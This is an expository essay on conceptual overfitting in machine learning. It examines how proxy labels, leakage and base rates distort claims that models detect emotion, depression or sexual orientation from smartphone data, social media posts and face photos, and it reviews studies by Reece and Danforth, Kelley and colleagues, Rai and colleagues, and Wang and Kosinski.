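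*A Review of Emotion Recognition Methods* (Kołakowska, Szwoch and Szwoch, 2020) includes real examples of proxy hopping. It covers 75 papers on recognizing emotion or mood with smartphone sensors. In several of them, researchers first classified the accelerometer signal into activities and then used the activity to predict emotion. One team sorted the signal into stationary, walking, running, driving and cycling with 94% accuracy, then combined the activity with light, sound and phone use to infer how long people slept. Other researchers got the activity from services that Google and Apple provide to app developers. This saves work, but a developer who uses such a service may never find out how often it is wrong about their own users.

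Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn that errors may compound from one step to the next. If each of two steps is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. A third independent step of the same quality would lower this to 51%. If the errors are not independent, two steps could both be right in as many as 80% of cases, if they always fail together, or as few as 60%, if they never do. The final answer may also be right by luck. If the errors are independent, both steps are yes-or-no choices, and a second error cancels the first, the answer is right in 64% + 4% = 68% of cases.

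Developers are more likely to miss this compounding if they test each step separately, or borrow the first step and quote its accuracy. If they instead compare the model's final predictions with people's reports of their emotions, the score already includes the errors from every step. The first step may also be the smaller problem. If it were 94% accurate and the second step 80%, both would be right about 75% of the time, and most of the loss would come from the second. An accelerometer measures motion, so it is a natural way to recognize walking. Inferring emotion from walking is much harder to justify, even if the model recognizes walking perfectly.

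### What data scientists report doing

*Measurement as Bricolage* studies how data scientists choose a target variable, which becomes the model's label. It is based on interviews in late 2023 with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each participant described a past project and then worked on an imaginary one, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". The interviewers offered several possible targets and asked which were better or worse. Then they showed how well models predicted each one and asked again.

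Participants cared about validity, but they weighed it against four other criteria, and sometimes gave up some of it to satisfy them.

| Criterion | What it means | What one participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance | How well a model can predict the target | Replaced a heart outcome with a kidney outcome that was easier to predict |
| Resource requirements | What the target costs to collect and maintain | Used results from an early lesson in place of further reading tests |
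| Portability | Whether the target works in other places | Used coarse health categories for animals, so that the model would work across veterinary clinics |
| Simplicity | How easy the target is to explain and maintain | Gave up a model that combined several outcomes, because colleagues distrusted it |

The kidney example is close to what Engelmann and Nissenbaum have in mind. The data scientist wanted to predict health complications of diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome. When that proved hard to predict, they switched to a measure of kidney function, which was strongly related to the available biomarkers. Those biomarkers were so close to the definition of the new outcome that it was unclear whether the model had found anything. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about it in a model for clinical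 use.

The reading example looks much better. The participant, who worked on an online maths tutoring platform, wanted to know whether rewritten content helped poor readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. More testing would have taken time away from lessons, so the team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students did in an early lesson. Before relying on this convenient proxy, the team checked it against the available test scores, which were a better measure.

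Several other participants checked validity, though they rarely used the term. One rejected the idea that a long stay in an emergency department shows how sick a patient is, because crowding and staff shortages also keep people waiting. Another printed student essays and asked former teachers to explain the scores the essays had received. A third worked with veterinarians on the definition of an animal disease, revising it 20 to 30 times until about 90% of the labels were right.

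One participant abandoned a project to predict the results of coeliac disease tests, even though the model had scored well. The model was meant for all patients in a general clinic, but the participant asked how the data had been collected and realized that doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked sick. Testing the model on held-out data from those patients could not have revealed this problem.

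The developers in these interviews did consider validity, in a practical way that depended on the project's stakes. This finding differs from an earlier paper by the philosopher Alexander Mussgnug, which argued that practitioners avoid questions of validity by treating measurement as prediction. The interviewers did agree that predictive performance weighed heavily. But these participants may have been more careful than most, since they came from the researchers' professional networks and all had training or work experience in their fields. They were also describing their own work.

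Even so, participants were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several had fixed minimums for performance, such as an AUC of 0.7, and one used that figure to decide whether to continue a project. None of the examples includes a comparable minimum for validity, and participants were often willing to relax that criterion. The interviewers suggest that participants were stricter about performance because it is a single number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence.

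### An experiment on choosing targets

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested what happens when people can see the performance score immediately. The 48 participants were students in science and technology subjects who had taken at least one course or tutorial in machine learning. Each participant used data from a survey of college students to choose a target for two tasks: identifying students whose academic performance had suffered because of COVID-19, and identifying students whose mental health had suffered.

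Each task offered ten yes-or-no survey outcomes. Participants could use one of them or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. For each target, the system trained a simple model and reported its recall, the share of people with the label whom the model flags. Guo and colleagues picked the outcomes so that the most relevant targets and the best-performing ones were different, and told participants to consider both qualities. Each participant used two of four versions of the system:

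- The baseline version gave no recommendations and showed only how well each model performed.
- The performance version listed the targets with the highest recall first.
- The relevance version listed the most relevant targets first and showed a relevance score.
- The combined version recommended targets that no other target beat on both relevance and recall, and showed both scores.

A language model produced the relevance score by comparing the wording of the target with that of the goal. Its scores matched people's judgments about as closely as those judgments matched each other.

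With the baseline and performance versions, participants chose targets with higher recall but lower relevance. Compared with the combined version, the baseline led to choices about 0.8 standard deviations higher in recall and about 1.2 lower in relevance. Participants' own judgments of relevance showed the same pattern. On average, baseline users began with highly relevant targets and moved towards better-performing ones as they tried more. Guo and colleagues call this tendency "performance bias".

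Choosing a less relevant target can be reasonable. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors would most like a warning 12 hours ahead, but a reliable warning 3 hours ahead may help them more. In this study, the drift looks like a mistake because participants didn't seem to notice it. Whichever version they used, they described their final choices as "moderately relevant", and on average they said they gave relevance and performance similar importance.

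Recall was a questionable measure of performance because it can rise merely when the target is more common. Joining two outcomes with "or" usually gives more students the label, and a model trained on a more common label tends to flag more people. This raises recall even if the model is no better at telling students apart. Participants may therefore have chosen less relevant targets for an improvement that was partly illusory. The participants were also students themselves, with at most 15 minutes per task and no stake in the result, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts might be less swayed by the numbers.

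Showing a relevance score reduced the bias, but the score would miss many cases of conceptual overfitting. It compares descriptions, so a target called "depressed" would look highly relevant to depression even if the questionnaire behind it was poor. It also doesn't measure whether the inputs are connected to the construct.

The interviews and the experiment suggest that developers who use convenient data usually aren't being careless. Making do with existing data can be reasonable, especially when collecting better data would burden schools or patients. But a developer can act reasonably at every step and still end up with a poor label, because it's easy to see when a change raises the score and often hard to see that it also makes the label less valid.

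### When a measure takes the concept's name

A poor label does more harm when its name hides its flaws. Researchers often say that a model predicts depression or poverty when it predicts a particular measure of depression or poverty. Critics such as Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach attribute this to computer scientists' lack of training in measurement. Mussgnug argues in *AI Operationalism* that the practice also serves a purpose.

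Mussgnug's main example is the wealth index from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which cover many developing countries. The index summarizes what households own, such as a television or a car. It has become the standard target for models that estimate poverty from satellite images or phone records. Yet development agencies don't use it much, partly because its values aren't comparable between countries or over time. It also changes slowly, while researchers promote these models as a source of frequent updates. According to Mussgnug, convenience best explains the index's popularity. It is freely available, and models predict it much more accurately than they predict income or consumption.

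Researchers say their models will help governments reduce poverty, so they need to show that the index captures the aspects of poverty that matter for a given policy. If they call the index "poverty", the model seems relevant without that argument, and the only question left is how accurately it predicts the index.

Mussgnug supports this explanation by observing that researchers equate the measure with the concept more often when they use the convenient index than when they predict established poverty measures. Mussgnug also observes that ignorance of the debates about measuring poverty can't fully explain the habit, because someone who knew nothing about them could still write "predicting the DHS wealth index". Naivety alone would explain it only if researchers didn't know the difference between a concept and a measurement of it.

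Neither observation is conclusive. Mussgnug supports the first with examples, not a systematic count, and a team in a hurry might both pick the convenient index and skip the discussion of what it means. The second may reflect convention, since people who know the difference may still write "poverty" because it is shorter and everyone else in the field does. However, Mussgnug doesn't claim that researchers plan any of this. The argument is about the wording's effect, and wording can make a model look more relevant even when people use it out of habit.

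Mussgnug relates the practice to operationalism, a view associated with the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations. On that view, length is whatever a specified way of measuring it gives. Mussgnug doubts that anyone who predicts poverty believes this about poverty, which people recognized long before there were surveys. In Mussgnug's account, researchers fix the word's meaning temporarily because doing so is useful, and limited, responsible use of the practice may have some value. A few researchers do this openly. In one paper, they state that "poverty" refers throughout to a particular international index, so readers at least know what the model predicts.

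The data scientist who switched to a kidney outcome could be just as open by saying that the model "predicts kidney function from related biomarkers." Saying that it "predicts complications of diabetes" would hide the compromise from anyone who later wanted to use the model in a clinic.

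## Depression from Instagram photos and tweets

Reece and Danforth (2017), in *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, analysed 43,950 photos from 166 people and concluded that depression leaves markers in what people post, even before a doctor diagnoses it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use this study as an example of conceptual overfitting. Its methods are simple by today's standards, but the published figures are detailed enough for readers to work out how well the model did. Later researchers, working with tweets and Facebook posts, ran some of the checks that this study lacked.

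### Who counted as depressed

Reece and Danforth recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, using two surveys. The survey for people with depression asked about their history of the illness and included the CES-D, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms. The survey for healthy people screened out anyone with a history of depression. Participants then let the researchers download all their Instagram posts. Of the 166 people in the final sample, 71 had a history of depression.

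The researchers put people in the depressed group if they reported a history of depression, including the date of a first diagnosis, and then used a questionnaire to exclude those whose current symptoms were mild. Engelmann and Nissenbaum are not quite right when they write that the researchers classified people as depressed or healthy based on their questionnaire answers. The original article said that the researchers had excluded people who scored 22 or higher, which would have removed the most depressed. Reece and Danforth later corrected this to 21 or lower.

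The label was somewhat better than its critics suggest, since it required both a reported diagnosis and current symptoms. But it also made the task easier than screening would be, because the depressed group excluded people who had recovered from depression, and clinics see many such patients. Reece and Danforth describe no symptom questionnaire for the healthy group, so some of its members may have had undiagnosed depression. They also describe no attempt to match the two groups by age or gender.

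The label was also a poor fit for the unit of prediction, the "user-day", which was everything one person posted on one day. Reece and Danforth chose this unit because a diagnosis doesn't mean that someone is depressed at every moment. But each day still carried its owner's label, so a day from years before the illness began counted as depressed, just like a day in the middle of it. A model trained on such labels learns to tell two groups of people apart, possibly by lasting habits unrelated to mood.

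### Why colour and faces

The model used the photos' average hue, saturation and brightness, but also whether the user had applied an Instagram filter, whether the photos contained faces and how many, how many likes and comments they received, and how many photos the user posted that day.

Reece and Danforth measured colour because, in earlier studies, healthy people had associated dark and grey colours with bad moods, and depressed people had preferred such colours. Another study had found that people who considered themselves depressed were more likely to see their surroundings as grey. Depression also tends to reduce social activity, so the researchers counted faces as a rough measure of a person's social life, and likes and comments as a measure of how others responded.

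Engelmann and Nissenbaum similarly ask developers to commit to assumptions about the construct before collecting data. Their phrase "conceptually under-representative" fits the photos better than "conceptually unrelated", which seems too strong. A taste for grey may accompany depression, but so might hundreds of other things, and many people without depression share that taste.

The colour results matched the earlier research. The depressed group's photos were bluer, greyer and darker. When depressed users applied a filter, they were especially likely to choose Inkwell, which turns a photo black and white. The social results were harder to interpret. The depressed group's photos received fewer likes but more comments. They were more likely to contain a face, but had fewer faces on average. Reece and Danforth suggest that depressed people may spend time in smaller groups. That may be true,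 but the result hardly tests the idea of reduced social activity, because finding faces in fewer of the photos would also have fitted that idea.

### How well the model did

Reece and Danforth report recall, specificity and precision but not accuracy, which we can recover from the scores they give. If p is the share of user-days labelled depressed, then

precision / (1 − precision) = recall / (1 − specificity) × p / (1 − p)

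For the model trained on all posts, precision was 0.604, recall 0.697 and specificity 0.478. The left side is therefore 1.525 and the first fraction on the right is 1.335, so p is about 0.533. Accuracy is then 0.697 × 0.533 + 0.478 × 0.467, or about 59%, compared with 53% for calling every user-day depressed.

A second model was trained on the same healthy participants but used only the depressed group's posts from before their first diagnosis. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 64%, but labeling every user-day healthy would have been right 62% of the time.

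For comparison, Reece and Danforth used a review of 118 studies of how well general practitioners recognize depression without a questionnaire. The first three rows of this table come from their article, and the other rows follow from those three.

| | Model, all posts | Model, posts before diagnosis | General practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 32% | 51% |
| Specificity | 48% | 83% | 81% |
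| Precision | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| Share labelled depressed | 53% | 38% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 59% | 64% | 75% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the larger group | 53% | 62% | 79% |
| Average of recall and specificity | 59% | 58% | 66% |
| Precision if 21% are depressed | 26% | 34% | 42% |

Reece and Danforth concluded that their model did considerably better than unassisted doctors, because most of its positive predictions were correct and most of the doctors' were not. But more than half of the model's user-days came from the depressed group, whereas only about a fifth of the doctors' patients were depressed, which by itself lowers the doctors' precision. Among 1,000 patients of whom 210 are depressed, the doctors would flag about 255 and be right about 107 of them, or 42%. The model trained on all posts would flag about 559 and be right about 146, or 26%, compared with 21% if everyone were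 flagged.

Reece and Danforth understate the doctors' accuracy in two other places. They write that doctors correctly diagnosed depressed patients only 42% of the time, but in their table that share is 51%, and 42% is the precision, the share of depression diagnoses that were correct. They also write that doctors were more likely than not to misdiagnose healthy people as depressed, but the doctors cleared 81% of healthy patients. The model did much worse on this measure. In the article's example of 100 user-days, the model finds 37 depressed days, misses 17 and raises 23 false alarms. Reece and Danforth call that a relatively low number of false alarms, but only 46 of the days are healthy, so the model flags half of them.

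They did call the comparison informal, and noted that comparing single scores this way isn't statistically sound. The comparison is also unfair to the model in one respect. Accuracy is misleading here, because the doctors would have been right more often by calling everyone healthy, yet that doesn't mean they should stop diagnosing depression. The average of recall and specificity is a better guide because it doesn't depend on how common the illness is. By that measure, guessing scores 50%, the models score 58% and 59%, and the doctors score 66%.

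Also, the doctors judged patients, while the model judged single days. There were 24,713 user-days, or about 149 per person. The model flagged about 70% of the depressed group's days and 52% of the healthy group's. Its errors can't be independent from one day to the next, because a healthy person who likes dark photos posts them week after week. If they were independent, counting each person's flagged days would classify nearly everyone correctly. The published scores are for user-days only, so they don't measure how well the model would classify people.

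### The same people in training and testing

Those scores may also be too high. Reece and Danforth averaged their results over five random iterations, but the article doesn't make clear whether they kept all of each person's days in either the training data or the test data. They did avoid another kind of leakage by not testing the first model on the earlier posts, some of which it had already trained on. But if they divided user-days at random, almost everyone in the test data was also in the training data. The model could then have learned that someone who posts two faded photos a day and gets about thirty likes belongs to the depressed group, and used that to classify the same person's other days in the test data.

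We can't tell from the score whether this happened. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is good at picking up such combinations. With so many days per person to learn from, we might expect it to do better than 59% if the same people were in both the training and test data. Perhaps the two sets had no people in common, or these inputs aren't distinctive enough to identify anyone. If the sets did share people, though, the model would probably do even worse on people it wasn't trained on.

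This kind of leakage has affected other research on depression. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* reviews models that estimate the severity of depression, many of them trained on a collection of recorded interviews called DAIC-WOZ. In its experiments, a model scored much higher when the same people appeared in both the training and test data. Without this overlap, the model consistently did worse than predicting the average severity for everyone. Interviews differ from Instagram posts, so the size of the effect may differ here, but a model that appears to work can still fail on new people.

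Even with a clean split, the small number of people makes the results uncertain. Reece and Danforth give standard deviations of about one percentage point, but these describe how much the scores varied between random runs on the same 166 people. If the model tended to get all of a person's days right or all of them wrong, the 95% margin of error for a sample of this size could be as large as 7.5 points, which is more than the model's advantage of about 6 points over always guessing "depressed". Likewise, the difference in filter use has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶³, but this calculation seems to treat photos as independent. A few people who posted often and favored Inkwell could have produced much of the difference.

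### What else the photos could reflect

Reece and Danforth recognized that people who receive a diagnosis may come to identify with it and choose photos that express it. The model would then detect how people chose to present themselves, not the illness. To rule this out, they trained their second model on posts made before the diagnosis. Most of the differences between the groups remained, though brightness became a less certain predictor and posting frequency was no longer useful.

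That check introduced a new difference between the groups. The healthy participants' photos continued up to the time of the study, while the depressed participants' photos stopped at their diagnosis, which for some may have been years earlier. Fashions in filters change, phone cameras improve, and people gain followers who like and comment on their photos. A model could use any of these changes to tell older photos from newer ones. The article contains no evidence that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out.

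They also asked other online workers to rate 13,184 of the photos for how happy, sad, interesting and likable they seemed. At least three people, who knew nothing about the poster, rated each photo. The raters found the depressed group's photos sadder and less happy, but their ratings had almost no correlation with colour. A photo that people found sad was hardly more likely to be blue, grey or dark.

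Reece and Danforth take this to mean that the computer detected signals of depression that people don't notice. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, it is also a missing piece of evidence, because we would expect two signs of one construct to agree. Depression can have several unrelated signs, so the lack of agreement doesn't refute the colour finding, but it weakens the simplest explanation for it, that people in low spirits post gloomy pictures.

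Even the direction of the colour finding is uncertain in the later literature. *Social Media for Mental Health*, a 2025 review, states confidently that photos can reveal depression, but it describes a study in which healthy users posted photos with higher hue values. Reece and Danforth found higher values in the depressed group. Average hue can also mislead because hue is an angle on a colour wheel. Red lies at both ends of the scale, so two almost identical reds can average out to blue-green unless the calculation allows for this.

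In *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019) studied far more people by replacing the questionnaire with a prediction. They trained a model on 28,749 Facebook users who had answered surveys, to predict depression and anxiety from the users' language. They checked the model on 887 Twitter users who had also taken surveys, then used it to score 4,132 others. They then looked for connections between those scores and the users' pictures, controlling for demographics. People with higher depression scores tended to have profile pictures that showed them alone and with less positive emotion, but not with more negative emotion.

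This is proxy hopping, since the label for the pictures was inferred from text. Guntuku and colleagues tested the first step on Twitter, which many developers don't do, but a weak first step still limits what the second can show. Suppose the language score correlates at 0.2 with a questionnaire, and a picture score correlates at 0.3 with the language score. If the pictures carry no information about depression beyond what the language carries, the picture score would correlate with the questionnaire at only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

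### One model and nine questionnaires

In a larger study, *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022), Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues examined how strongly language on Twitter is connected to depression, and whether the connection is specific to depression. They recruited 1,450 people, nearly all through an online work platform that paid them €2.50 each. They then removed those who failed an attention check or had too few tweets in English, which left 1,006. Each person filled in nine questionnaires, one on depression and eight on other aspects of mental health.

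The researchers collected each participant's tweets, retweets and likes from the previous year and ran them through a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). LIWC uses a fixed dictionary of about 6,400 words and word stems to measure things like how often someone uses "I", the past tense or words for negative emotions. The researchers trained a regression model on 70% of the participants to predict depression scores from these measures, then tested it on the other 30%.

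The model explained 2.5% of the variance in depression scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.16. Its typical error was only about 1% smaller than if it had predicted the average score for everyone. A model given only age and gender did better, explaining 3.9% of the variance, and adding the language measures raised this to 4.5%. Kelley and colleagues concluded from simulations that their sample was large enough to detect a correlation twice as large as the one they found.

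They then compared the depression model's predictions with the same people's scores on the other eight questionnaires, without retraining the model. Schizotypy, in the second row, refers to personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia.

| Questionnaire | R² of the depression model |
|---|---|
| Generalized anxiety | 0.041 |
| Schizotypy | 0.035 |
| Depression | 0.025 |
| Social anxiety | 0.025 |
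| Eating disorders | 0.011 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.011 |
| Apathy | 0.008 |
| Alcohol abuse | −0.012 |
| Impulsivity | Below 0 |

The model had learned to predict depression but was at least as good at predicting anxiety and schizotypy. The test included only about 300 people, so the differences among the top four rows could easily be chance, and we shouldn't conclude that the model really measures anxiety. But the results show no sign of discriminant validity for depression, and the model seems to respond to something broader, such as general distress.

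Kelley and colleagues point out that this is partly because mental illnesses tend to occur together. Someone diagnosed with major depression is 8.2 times as likely as other people to have generalized anxiety disorder too, and all nine questionnaires correlated with one another. Even an excellent measure of depression would therefore predict anxiety to some extent. We would still expect it to predict depression best, and formal tests can check whether a model does.

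The overlap also casts doubt on frequent use of "I" and "me" as a marker of depression. Psychologists have long associated the two, and some attribute the link to depressed people's focus on themselves. Kelley and colleagues trained separate models for each questionnaire 100 times and recorded how often each language measure was useful. First-person singular pronouns were useful in 66% of the depression models, but in 96% of those for schizotypy and nearly all of those for eating disorders and generalized anxiety. When the researchers grouped the questionnaire items into three broad dimensions and removed what the dimensions had in common, these pronouns were most closely tied to compulsivity and intrusive thoughts.

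More text helped only a little, with an R² of 0.043 for the quarter of participants with the most Twitter activity. Likes alone gave 0.026 and tweets alone 0.010, probably because there were over three times as many likes. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that a different platform or richer language measures might do better. They also note that brain scans show similarly weak correlations with mental illness, and that weak correlations can still help researchers test theories about groups. But they thought the data gave people little reason to fear that their tweets would unintentionally reveal their mental health. This supports Engelmann and Nissenbaum's case against the belief that everything can be inferred from everything, at least for the methods of 2022.

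### When tweets supply the label

Many earlier studies reported much better results than this. One reason is that they often identified depressed people from the same sort of text the model would read, such as a tweet announcing a diagnosis. Kelley and colleagues tested what difference this makes by labeling the same 1,006 people in two ways.

For the first label, they divided people at a standard cut-off on the depression questionnaire. A random forest predicted this label with 57% accuracy and an AUC of 0.57. For the second, they counted anyone who had used a word beginning with "depress" at least once as depressed, which was 44% of participants. They removed every day on which someone had used such a word, so the model couldn't rely on those words. Even so, it predicted the second label with 83.6% accuracy and an AUC of 0.83.

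The people and the type of model were the same, and the text was nearly the same, so the improvement came from the label. Kelley and colleagues attribute the improvement to circularity. People who talk about depression also talk about related subjects on other days and have a recognizable way of writing. Deleting the days with the keyword doesn't remove those subjects or that writing style.

An even simpler cause may be that the label depends largely on how much someone tweets. About 2% of all days with tweets contained the keyword. If that were the chance for everyone on every day they tweeted, a person with five days of tweets would have a 10% chance of using the keyword at least once, and a person with 100 days would have an 87% chance. Participants wrote anywhere from 43 to 163,700 words over the year. One of the model's inputs was a word count, so the model may have partly separated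 people who tweeted a lot from people who tweeted little.

Only half of the people who used the keyword met the questionnaire's cut-off for depression. If we trust the questionnaire, even a model that predicted the keyword label perfectly would be wrong about half the people it flagged. People can use the keyword without being depressed, for example when they call the weather depressing or worry about a depressed friend. People who discuss their own diagnosis in public also aren't among the undiagnosed people a screening program is supposed to find.

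Kelley and colleagues cite earlier research with similar results. It defined groups by their membership of mental health forums but made predictions from their posts elsewhere, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rarely exceeded 0.5. To match the size of a well-known 2013 study, Kelley and colleagues also ran an analysis on only the 476 participants with the most words. Using a questionnaire label, they reached 59% accuracy, compared with 68% in the 2013 study. The 2013 study had about twice as many posts per person, which may explain some of the gap. It also used cross-validation over its whole dataset, without a separate test set, which tends to inflate scores.

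### Black and White Facebook users

A prediction that holds across a whole sample can fail for many of the people in it. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. All had filled in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, and shared their status updates.

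Across the whole sample, people who were more depressed used "I" and "me" more often, as earlier research had found. But this was true only among White participants. Black participants used these words more overall, and their use varied about as much from person to person as White participants' use did, but it didn't rise with depression. The researchers also identified 23 topics of negative emotion that were related to depression. For five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, the relationship held only for White participants.

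They then trained one model on each group's language, using similar amounts of data, and tested both models on held-out people from both groups. The table shows the correlations between the predictions and the questionnaire scores.

| Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained on Black users did no better with other Black users, so the gap in the first row does not look like the familiar problem of a group missing from the training data, for which the usual remedy is to add data from that group. Rai and colleagues repeated the test with inputs from BERT, a language model from 2018, and got the same pattern with lower correlations. The difference between 0.392 and 0.132 is far too large to be chance in groups of this size. The model trained on Black users also did better on White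 users than on Black ones (0.204 against 0.126), which surprised the researchers, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

It is unclear why the signal is so much weaker. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as tone of voice or speed of speech. Rai also told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that the model might need more data from Black people, or that stigma might stop them from showing signs of depression on social media.

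De Freitas (2024) favours explanations of this second sort in a published reply, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, arguing that the results may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Status updates are public and short, and people who face prejudice have extra reason to keep their troubles for private conversations. De Freitas also points out that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer language models were trained on far more everyday writing, probably including more by Black authors.

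The stigma explanation fits the evidence fairly well, because stigma would weaken the signal whichever group the model had trained on. BERT's limitations can't fully explain the gap, since it also appeared when the inputs were simple counts of words and topics in the participants' posts. The label may also contribute. If the PHQ-9 measured depression less accurately in Black participants, every model's predictions would correlate less well with it in that group, even if the posts were equally revealing. Comparing the posts with clinical interviews would help separate these possibilities.

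The gap matters to anyone using such a model, whatever its cause. Public health researchers have tested programs that scan social media for rises in depression across a population. The computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury, who led the 2013 Twitter study, told Science News that the new findings could have "profound public health implications", because these programs might miss depression in a large part of the population. A rise in depression among Black users could leave a program's output almost unchanged, and officials might conclude that depression had not risen.

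The correlation of 0.392 for White participants is also much higher than the 0.16 that Kelley and colleagues found on Twitter. The first corresponds to about 15% of the variance and the second to about 2.5%. The two studies differed in platform, questionnaire, language measures and countries, so we can't say which difference was responsible. But the weak result on Twitter doesn't show that social media language is always this uninformative, and a good result on one platform is only weak evidence of what to expect on another.

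### Since then

Later reviews of the field have found many of the same faults. Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* describes a review in which about 17% of the studies didn't properly divide their data into training, validation and test sets. Many measured performance by accuracy alone, even though only a small minority of the users in their data were depressed. Researchers can fix these methodological faults without considering what depression is.

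It is also unclear whether the language markers are specific to depression. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a more recent study of how people describe events from their own lives, linked language to depressive symptoms in stories about negative events but not positive ones. Its discussion leaves open whether these links reflect depression in particular or a broader tendency towards negative emotion, and cites the findings on race as a further reason for caution. *Social Media for Mental Health* still presents differences in photo colour as evidence that depression can be detected from images, but does not address whether the same differences would also appear in people with anxiety.

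De Freitas may be right that newer language models would do better, but the reply reports no test of this. A convincing test would need people from several groups and platforms, a label that doesn't come from their posts, and measures of conditions other than depression. It would also need to score separately how well a model recognizes depression that people describe and how well it infers depression that they never mention. A current language model can easily understand a post saying that someone's antidepressants have stopped working, and this isn't conceptual overfitting because the post is highly relevant to depression. Reece and Danforth attempted the second, harder task with photos, and Kelley and colleagues attempted it with word counts. De Freitas and colleagues found that many AI-based apps respond better to explicit statements about self-harm than to vague ones, which suggests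 that success at the first task shouldn't count as evidence of success at the second.

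## Sexual and political orientation from photographs of faces

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a model could often identify which of two people was gay from their photos on a dating website. Their article, *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans*, became one of the best-known examples of AI inferring a sensitive fact from ordinary data, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention it alongside the Instagram study. Other researchers have since obtained broadly similar scores with other photos, so most of the dispute is about which features of the photos the model used.

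Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photos of white users from public profiles on an American dating site. They labeled each user's sexual orientation by the gender of the partner the user was looking for. They ran each photo through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities. Without its last layer, the network turns a face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these to 500 and fitted a logistic regression to them, separately for men and women. Only the regression was trained on the sexual orientation labels. A newer network than VGG-Face would raise the same question about which features of a photo carry the information.

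Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model identified the gay man 81% of the time. Its accuracy for women was 71%. With five photos of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. People who judged the same photos were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

### What the score means for one person

These scores are AUCs, which measure how often the model picks out the gay person from a pair in which exactly one person is gay. Someone who used the model on the public would instead have to pick a cut-off and apply it to a population that is mostly straight.

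Suppose a model has 80% recall and 80% specificity, and 5% of a group of 10,000 people are gay. The model flags 400 of the 500 gay people, but it also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 straight people. Only 400 of the 2,300 people it flags, or about 17%, are gay.

An AUC of 0.81 is somewhat worse than this. If the scores of gay and straight people follow bell curves of equal width, recall and specificity are both about 73% at the cut-off where they are equal. With a stricter cut-off, the people flagged are more likely to be gay, but most gay people are missed.

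| Model and cut-off | Gay people flagged, of 500 | Straight people flagged, of 9,500 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity both 80% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| AUC 0.81, recall and specificity both 73% | 366 | 2,540 | 13% |
| AUC 0.81, specificity 99% | 70 | 95 | 42% |

The base rate also depends on whom we count. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans. About 6% identified as gay or lesbian, but 10% of men and 20% of women reported some attraction to their own sex. At a base rate of 10%, the precision in the first row would be 31%. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to sorting everyone into "gay" and "straight". They suggest that a classifier should at least have a third answer for uncertain cases.

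### Face shape or self-presentation

Wang and Kosinski drew on prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to male fetuses being exposed to too little male hormone in the womb, or female fetuses to too much. They expected this to give gay men more feminine faces and lesbians more masculine ones. They accepted that their model also used grooming, but they had trained a second model only on the positions of points on the face. With five photos, it scored 85% for men and 70% for women. Using the outline of the face alone, the scores were 75% and 63%. Wang and Kosinski thought grooming was unlikely to explain that result, since people can't easily change the outline of their face.

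Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked at Google, and Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton, replied that the outline of a face in a photo depends on where the camera is. A camera held low makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. In Wang and Kosinski's composite pictures, the nostrils are more visible on the straight man and the lesbian, as they would be if those groups tended to hold the camera lower. VGG-Face doesn't completely ignore such differences, though it is supposed to. Tom White trained a classifier on its output to recognize faces turned to the right, and the classifier made no mistakes on 576 test images.

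The survey data also suggest simpler explanations for two differences that Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones. First, the composite gay man had a fainter beard. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties. Fashion explains that pattern more easily than hormones before birth. Second, the composite straight man had darker skin, which could be because straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

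Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to match the model using survey answers alone. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the one who didn't wear eyeshadow was the lesbian, and flipped a coin if both or neither wore it. This rule was right 63% of the time. Such a rule scores 50% plus half the difference between the groups, so straight women must have been about 26 percentage points more likely to wear eyeshadow. Adding six more questions, on topics such as lipstick, hair length and glasses, raised the score to 70%, almost the same as the face model's 71%. Height, a real physical difference between the groups, gave only 51%.

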